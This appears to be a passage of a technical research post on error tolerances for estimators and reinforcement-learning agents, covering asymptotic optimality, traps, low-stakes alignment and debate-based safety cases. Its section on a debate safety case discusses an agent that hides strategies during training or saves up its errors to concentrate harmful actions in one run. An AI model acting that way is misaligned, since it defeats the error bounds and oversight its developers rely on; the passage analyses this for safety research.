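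A slack of 1/k² in squared error is not enough either, because estimating "L and f" as 0 instead of the correct 1/(2k) raises the mean squared error by only 1/(4k²). To guarantee anything about the ratio, the squared-error slack has to shrink faster than 1/k². If the user sets the accuracy parameter, a simple remedy is to run an orthogonal estimator at accuracy ka instead of a, and an ordinary optimal one at k²a².

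If the slack only has to tend to zero, it may no longer do so after conditioning on any event whose probability α(k) also tends to zero. Conditioning divides the slack by α(k), and since α(k) is itself a permitted slack, the result can be 1. *Quasi-optimal predictors* describes the properties of estimators with this kind of slack as completely parallel to those of estimators with negligible slack. For conditioning, this can be true only if the probability of the condition stays above some fixed positive level.

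The averaged tolerance has the same limitation. It allows a weighted sum of slack of up to M log log p(k), and conditioning raises this bound to k·M log log p(k). For k = 1,000, M = 1 and p(k) = k, the original bound allows an estimator to have a slack of 1 for about seven squarings of the budget, while the bound after conditioning allows about 6,900 squarings. The slack must still fall eventually for each fixed k, but the budget at which it falls is no longer related to the original tolerance.

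*Reflection with optimal predictors* defines the stabilizer of a tolerance as the set of functions by which we can multiply any permitted slack and still have a permitted slack. Its theorem on conditional estimates requires 1/α to be in the stabilizer. For negligible slack, the stabilizer contains every polynomial, so 1/α can grow polynomially. For slack of order 1/k, or slack that merely tends to zero, 1/α must stay below a constant.

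### Conditions that are false

A conditional estimator also gives an answer when its condition L is false. In formal logic a false premise implies everything, so it isn't useful to ask what would follow from L. But an efficient reasoner who cannot tell that L is false may still have a well-defined estimate given L.

Under the definition, only a conditional estimator's answers to questions in L count. If a fast program can recognise L, the estimator's other answers are arbitrary. For example, if L is the set of questions that start with a 1, one optimal estimator could report 0 on all other questions and another could report 1. Theorem 5.4 shows that answers outside L are not arbitrary when L is hard to predict.

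Let P and Q be conditional estimators for f given L, and let R now be an orthogonal estimator for L itself. The squared difference (P − Q)² is an efficient test, so R's error has almost no correlation with it:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,(P-Q)^2]\approx\mathbb{E}[\chi\,(P-Q)^2].$$

By the uniqueness theorem, P and Q nearly agree on L, so the right-hand side is small. If R never falls below some positive number r, the left-hand side is at least r times the mean squared difference over all questions. P and Q must therefore nearly agree even where L is false:

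$$\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]\le\frac{\varepsilon_P+\varepsilon_Q+\varepsilon_R}{r}.$$

Here ε_P and ε_Q are the slacks of P and Q on L, each multiplied by the probability of L, and ε_R is the slack of R. If all three are 0.0001 and R never gives L a probability below 2%, the mean squared difference is at most 0.015.

If L is completely unpredictable, R can always report α, so r = α and the bound is no worse than for conditioning itself. If L is partly predictable, r is smaller, and the bound grows by a further factor of α/r.

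For example, let b be a hidden bit, let c be a bit that anyone can read from the question, and let L be the event that b is 1. We want to know whether b and c differ, given L. When b is 1, they differ exactly when c is 0, so a fast program can answer 1 − c. When b is 0, the true answer is c. But since nobody can tell which case applies, the theorem requires every orthogonal conditional estimator to answer approximately 1 − c in both. This is the natural answer to "if b were 1, would b and c differ?"

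Kosoy cites a suggestion that such answers could help with paradoxes in decision theory, where an agent has to consider what would happen if it took an action it will not take. The theorem helps only if the agent cannot predict its own choice too well, because when R gives an action a probability close to zero, r is tiny and the bound becomes useless.

The table shows how each operation affects the slack. The rows on conditions assume orthogonal estimators, and the others assume optimal ones. "Kept" means the result stays within the tolerance.

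| Operation | Negligible | Order 1/k | Order 1/a, with a set by the user | Vanishing at every size | Averaged over budgets ($\mathcal{F}_{\mathrm{uni}}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two estimates, or product of two independent ones | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Mean squared difference between two optimal estimators | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| From optimal to orthogonal | Kept | 1/√k | Kept at accuracy a² | Kept | Not always kept |
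| Calibration error on a fixed share of questions | Kept | 1/√k | Kept at accuracy a² | Kept | Not always kept |
| Condition with a fixed probability | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Condition with probability 1/k | Kept | No guarantee | Kept at accuracy ka | No guarantee | Not always kept |
| False condition to which R always gives at least 1/k | Kept | No guarantee | Kept at accuracy ka | No guarantee | Not always kept |

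## Which tolerance suits an agent whose rare mistakes matter

After an estimator gets one question wrong, the next still comes from the same distribution, but an agent's mistake can change every situation that follows. A robot that drives off a cliff, for example, cannot try again. A small average error therefore guarantees less about an agent than about an estimator, and the right tolerance depends on how much harm a single error can do.

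The usual model of such an agent comes from reinforcement learning. At each step t the agent takes an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't know the environment, whose responses may depend on the whole history. A discount function gives the reward at step i a weight γ_i, and the value of a policy π at step t is the weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on:

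$$V^\pi_t=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i .$$

Under geometric discounting, γ_i = γ^i for a fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, so the agent hardly looks further ahead than that.

### Optimal play in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two ideals. Let V*_t be the value of the best policy from the agent's current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall V*_t − V^π_t tends to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of the shortfall tends to zero:

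$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(V^*_t-V^\pi_t\big)\to 0 .$$

An example in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent can be weakly optimal without being strongly optimal. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. The agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps. Its average shortfall tends to zero, so it is weakly optimal, but its shortfall is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, so it is not strongly optimal.

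Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", meaning runs that cover a quarter of the discount weight (three steps if γ = 0.9). Now suppose the environment is changed so that, from then on, a long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent sees the same rewards as before, so it never discovers the change. It keeps earning at most 1/2, while the best policy is worth at least 3/4.

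Weak optimality is possible in these environments under geometric discounting, because it allows the agent to keep exploring, but more and more rarely. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts on the first environment in a list of all the computable ones that fits everything it has seen. At step i it also starts, with probability 1/i, a burst of about log i random actions. On average, bursts take up fewer than 150 of the first million steps. If the agent kept losing a fixed amount of reward by acting on a wrong model, infinitely many bursts would begin at times when it was losing that much. In one of them it would happen to choose the best actions for long enough to expose the error.

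If only one sequence of 45 actions exposes the error, a random burst has about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of producing it. The agent starts only about ln T bursts in T steps, so it may need around e^(3.5 × 10¹³) steps to expose the error, a number with about 15 trillion digits.

Even weak optimality is sometimes impossible. No computable deterministic policy achieves it, because a computable environment can compute the agent's next action and reward only the other one. If the weights are 1/(i(i + 1)), the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, and no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. Exploring far enough ahead at step t would take about t more steps, so exploring repeatedly would use up a fixed share of the agent's life.

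Randomized policies can do better, because they can explore at step t with probability 1/t, which tends to zero, and still explore infinitely often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to construct Inq, which is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as its horizon stays bounded. For each length m, Inq looks for the m-step expedition from which it expects to learn most about its environment. At each step it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information, but never more than 1/(m²(m + 1)). Its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so the exploration dies out. Long expeditions are very rare from the start. For a ten-step expedition, the limit is 1/1,100 at each step, so the chance of completing it by deliberate exploration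 is at most about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

Thompson sampling is a simpler method in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues proved that its expected shortfall tends to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. But it is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each exploration. In their counterexample, the agent has to take a second useless step after the first, which leaves a shortfall of at least 0.045 if γ = 0.9. This happens infinitely often, although its probability at any given step tends to zero.

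Neither convergence in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. The agent with the two levers is weakly optimal but doesn't converge in mean. For the other direction, suppose an agent errs throughout the steps from 2^j to 2^(j+1) with probability 1/j, independently for each j. The chance of an error at a given step tends to zero, so the agent converges in mean. But with probability 1 it has infinitely many of these bad stretches, and at the end of each, at least half of all its decisions so far have been wrong, so it isn't weakly optimal.

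| Ideal | What tends to zero | Who achieves it | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall, with probability 1 | Inq, with a bounded horizon | No deterministic policy |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Thompson sampling | No known rate |
| Weak | The running average of the shortfall | Lattimore and Hutter's agent, in deterministic environments | No computable deterministic policy |

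### Traps

All three ideals measure how far the agent falls short of the best policy from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters a "hell" it can never leave counts as optimal from then on, because the best policy would do no better there. Regret is stricter because it compares the agent with one that behaved well from the beginning. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling's average regret tends to zero, but only if the agent can recover almost completely from any past behaviour. In an environment with traps, regret can grow in proportion to time.

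An asymptotically optimal agent also has a reason to walk into traps, since any of them might contain a hidden reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem to this effect in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assuming that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Then, for any event, a strongly optimal agent either causes it or eventually loses every recognisable opportunity to do so, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

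For the proof, suppose that an agent keeps coming across cliffs but jumps off only seven in its whole life. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the eighth jump brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the eighth jump in the second environment either. Its shortfall there never vanishes, which contradicts strong optimality. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every computable plan infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is about 0.004%.

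A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents when opportunities take up a fixed share of their time. Cohen and colleagues count Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues had left that open.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the second outcome, since it also applies to an agent whose operators have blocked every way it could be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. They reply that an advanced agent in the real world could become unable to destroy itself only by losing many ordinary abilities too. The theorem also gives no time by which either outcome must occur. If an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and one exploration in a hundred is fatal, its chance of surviving T steps falls roughly like T^(−0.01). This tends to zero, but after a million steps it is still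 about 87%.

The agent has to test the eighth jump because it must do well in every computable environment, however far-fetched. A Bayesian agent, which weighs environments by their probability, can stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always pays 1/2, and a risky one pays either 1 from some unknown step onwards or nothing forever. With γ = 0.9, it is worth trying the risky action at the start. But if it still pays nothing at step 100, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

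$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again, so it accepts a chance of about 1% of missing the better reward forever. This violates asymptotic optimality, but it seems a sensible choice, and all the more so if the risky action can kill.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different goal, in which the agent leaves exploration to a mentor, who can protect it only from dangers that the mentor avoids. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. They report that Kosoy had earlier proved a stronger result, that the agent's total regret stays finite, for a narrower setting with finitely many fully observable states and a mentor who always has some chance of choosing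 the best action.

### How many errors a rate allows

An agent that makes T = 1,000,000 decisions with an error rate of T^(−1/2), or one in a thousand, makes about 1,000 errors. That may be acceptable if people can correct each error, as with a wrongly sorted email, but it is far too many if a single error can be fatal.

| Error rate per decision | Expected errors, T = 10⁶ | Expected errors, T = 10¹² |
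|---|---|---|
| 1/log log T | 230,000 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
| T^(−1/2) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/T | 1 | 1 |
| 1/T² | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| 2^(−√T) | about 10⁻²⁹⁵ | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰¹⁸ |

An error rate that tends to zero can still produce more and more errors. Even at a rate of 1/T, an agent whose errors are independent has only about a 37% chance of making T decisions without an error. A designer who knows T can require a rate of 1/T² instead.

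An agent that is meant to run forever has no T. If the risk of a fatal error is 1/t at each step t from the second onwards, the chance of surviving to step T is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\dots\times\tfrac{T-1}{T}=\tfrac1T,$$

or one in a million after a million steps. If the risk is 1/t², the corresponding product tends to 1/2, so the agent has an even chance of surviving forever. Both risks shrink polynomially. The difference is that the second adds up to a finite total, and a designer who wants better odds has to make that total smaller.

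### Low stakes and catastrophes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) divides the problem of aligning AI systems (getting them to do what people intend) into two parts, according to how serious errors are. The first covers low-stakes situations, where people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters there, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The second part is preventing catastrophes, which Christiano finds harder to formulate.

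Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and let d be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of order

$$\rho\,d\,\sqrt T .$$

If a decision can cost at most $10 and d = 100, this comes to $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 per decision, ignoring constant factors. If a single decision can cost $10 billion, it comes to $10¹⁵, and the guarantee is worthless.

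Christiano argues that when stakes are low, training the system on the right objective is enough. The system may handle new kinds of cases badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become serious. The total loss is the sum of the losses from each step, so the standard √T bounds for online learning apply if the training loss is convex. The training loss isn't convex for neural networks, and Christiano has only heuristic reasons to expect a similar bound for them.

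Christiano argues that this assumption doesn't remove the dangerous part of the problem, because low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster. Even if every big change took thousands of small steps, the situation could get steadily worse if people couldn't understand what each step was doing.

### Debate and its error terms

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this idea to an AI research agent trained through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins. They sketch an argument that the agent, working in a sealed data centre, cannot do unacceptable harm. In their argument, training brings the agent's error rate down to ε′, continued training keeps the rate below ε in use, and causing harm would take at least Z bad actions. They assume that the agent does not hide good strategies during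 training, that the debate rules defeat false arguments whose flaw neither side can find, and that the judges are not systematically wrong. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

They give the total loss as being of order

$$\rho\,d\sqrt T+\rho\,\varepsilon' T .$$

The first term comes from adapting to new cases and grows more slowly than T. The second comes from errors that training never removes and grows in proportion to T. With d = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, the two are equal at a million decisions, but at 100 million the second is ten times larger. After that, only a smaller ε′ helps, not better adaptation.

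The step from ε to Z also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run with ε = 0.1%, so that it takes ten bad actions on average, and suppose harm requires 50. If the errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But an agent that saves up its errors could make 50 of them in one run out of five and none in the others. Its average would still be ten, but it would cause harm in 20% of runs. Buhl and colleagues recognise that errors may be coordinated, and they reset the data centre after every run so that errors cannot accumulate across runs, but this doesn't prevent coordination within a run. If one bad action is enough to cause harm, an average of ten offers no protection.

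Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when stakes are high, because a few errors can do serious harm before retraining corrects them. One of their ideas for such cases is to apply the error bound to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a set of debate rules. Its proof allows an error of up to δ in each round and adds these errors up over the whole debate. With ten rounds and δ = 0.001, the errors can contribute up to 0.01. The guarantee also holds only on average over a distribution of questions.

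*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for every individual question. One debater, Alice, supports a claim with many smaller ones. For example, she might argue that a statistical method is sound because most of the 99 published papers on it support it, and then name 66 that do. If the method is not sound, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 claims are false. The other debater, Bob, then has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim by picking one at random. If Alice named only 50 papers, a single false claim could change the conclusion, so she would lose under the rules because her argument is too fragile.

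The debate then continues in the same way on the paper that Bob picked, until the claims are simple enough for a human to judge. Let s measure how fragile Alice's arguments may be, with s = 4 in the example. If the debate goes through d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least s^(−d). An honest Alice who can break the question down robustly always wins, so the judge can repeat the debate r times and reject the answer if Alice loses even once. A false answer then gets through with probability at most

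$$(1-s^{-d})^r\le e^{-r/s^d}.$$

With s = 4 and d = 5, it takes about 4,700 debates to bring the error below 1% and about 19,000 to bring it below 10⁻⁸. Checking every claim would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion. If s^d is polynomial in the size of the question, a polynomial number of debates can make the error negligible. An average-case guarantee doesn't allow this, because repeating a method that always fails on the same 0.1% of questions won't correct those failures.

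Li and colleagues also prove that if every step is at least this fragile, any method that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts needs at least (1 − 2ε)s^d verdicts to achieve an error rate of ε. In the example, that is about 1,000 verdicts for an error rate of 1%. All these figures assume that the human verdicts are correct, and more debates won't correct a misconception that the judge shares with everyone else.

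### What low average regret implies about an agent

Good average performance also puts constraints on how an agent works inside. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several "selection theorems" of this kind. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. If the event has probability p, let m = |p − 1/2| be the margin of the bet. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w has a regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, of

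$$\delta=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For an event with probability 80%, m is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75, so an agent whose regret on such bets averages 1% makes the worse bet at most 1.3% of the time. To do this well on many different bets, it needs some internal way to predict the results of its actions.

The agent may also need memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.3. An agent that doesn't remember the difference must often bet wrongly in one of them. If 10% of the tests are of this kind, its average regret is at least 3.75%.

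When the agent can observe the state of its environment completely, its bets even reveal approximate transition probabilities. If each test counts successes over n attempts, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most about

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{0.75},$$

where δ̄ is the average regret, again with a margin of 0.3. For n = 10,000 and δ̄ = 1%, this is about 0.033.

These results guarantee little about rare situations. If only one test in a thousand concerns a certain danger, an agent with an average regret of 1% could still lose every bet about it. To guarantee that the agent usually bets correctly there, the average regret has to be well below 0.075%. Nayebi stresses that the theorems cannot force an agent to make distinctions that no test requires. The theorem about transition probabilities also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which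 excludes permanent traps. So low average regret is good evidence that an agent understands ordinary events, but not that it understands rare or irreversible dangers.

### Choosing a tolerance

Negligible slack is the right tolerance when an adversary chooses the questions or the number of attempts. It also suits agents that have to reason about improbable events, since conditioning on such an event magnifies the slack. But an optimal estimator may not exist under this tolerance, and learning from polynomially many samples cannot generally achieve it. A designer doesn't have to require it of the whole agent, however. A cipher can provide it under a standard assumption, and so can a repeated check if each repetition has an independent chance of catching the error.

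If the designer knows how many decisions the agent will make, an accuracy parameter is usually enough. To keep the total risk over a million decisions below 1%, the designer can ask for an error rate of 10⁻⁸. With a class of a million rules, the formulas for learning from random examples then require about 1.8 billion examples if one of the rules is always right. If none is, it takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ examples to get within 10⁻⁸ of the best rule, which may itself be too unreliable. A more basic problem is that an agent cannot learn about fatal errors by making them. Simulations, records of other people's accidents and a careful mentor can supply some of the missing examples, but only for dangers that somebody has already met or imagined. This problem matters much less when the stakes are low, because the agent can learn from its own errors.

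Lattimore and Hutter themselves raise the main complaint about a tolerance that only requires the shortfall to vanish eventually: in practice, "we usually care about more immediate behaviour". An agent can satisfy this tolerance and still be useless or dead by any given date. Existence proofs under a loose tolerance still show that the ideal isn't contradictory. Inq did this for strong optimality eight years after the proof that no deterministic policy could achieve it, and Kosoy's theorem did it for estimators. Impossibility proofs are even more useful, because they also hold for every stricter tolerance. If an agent must try everything to make its shortfall tend to zero in all computable environments, requiring a faster rate in the same environments cannot make it safer.

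The remaining option is to give up asymptotic ideals and ask for an explicit bound on the number of mistakes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) gives one for deterministic environments. Its agent starts with a finite list of possible environments and acts on the most promising one until something contradicts it. The agent can be noticeably worse than optimal only within one horizon of a contradiction, and each contradiction removes at least one environment from the list. With 1,000 environments and a horizon of 44 steps, the agent takes fewer than 44,000 bad steps in its entire life.

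But this bound also measures each step from the agent's current position. Driving off the cliff uses up at most 44 of the 44,000 allowed bad steps, and every later step counts as optimal. A finite bound protects the agent from fatal errors only if it limits their total probability over the agent's lifetime.

Leike and colleagues doubt that finite guarantees are possible for general environments without further assumptions. They are probably right, but such assumptions can be useful because people can examine them one at a time, as Buhl and colleagues do for debate. Confirming the resulting numbers by experiment is harder. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 10⁻⁸ takes about 300 million independent trials without a failure, under the same conditions that the agent will face in use. If failures are fatal, the trials have to take place somewhere else, such as in a simulation,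 and somebody then has to show that the simulation contains the same hazards.
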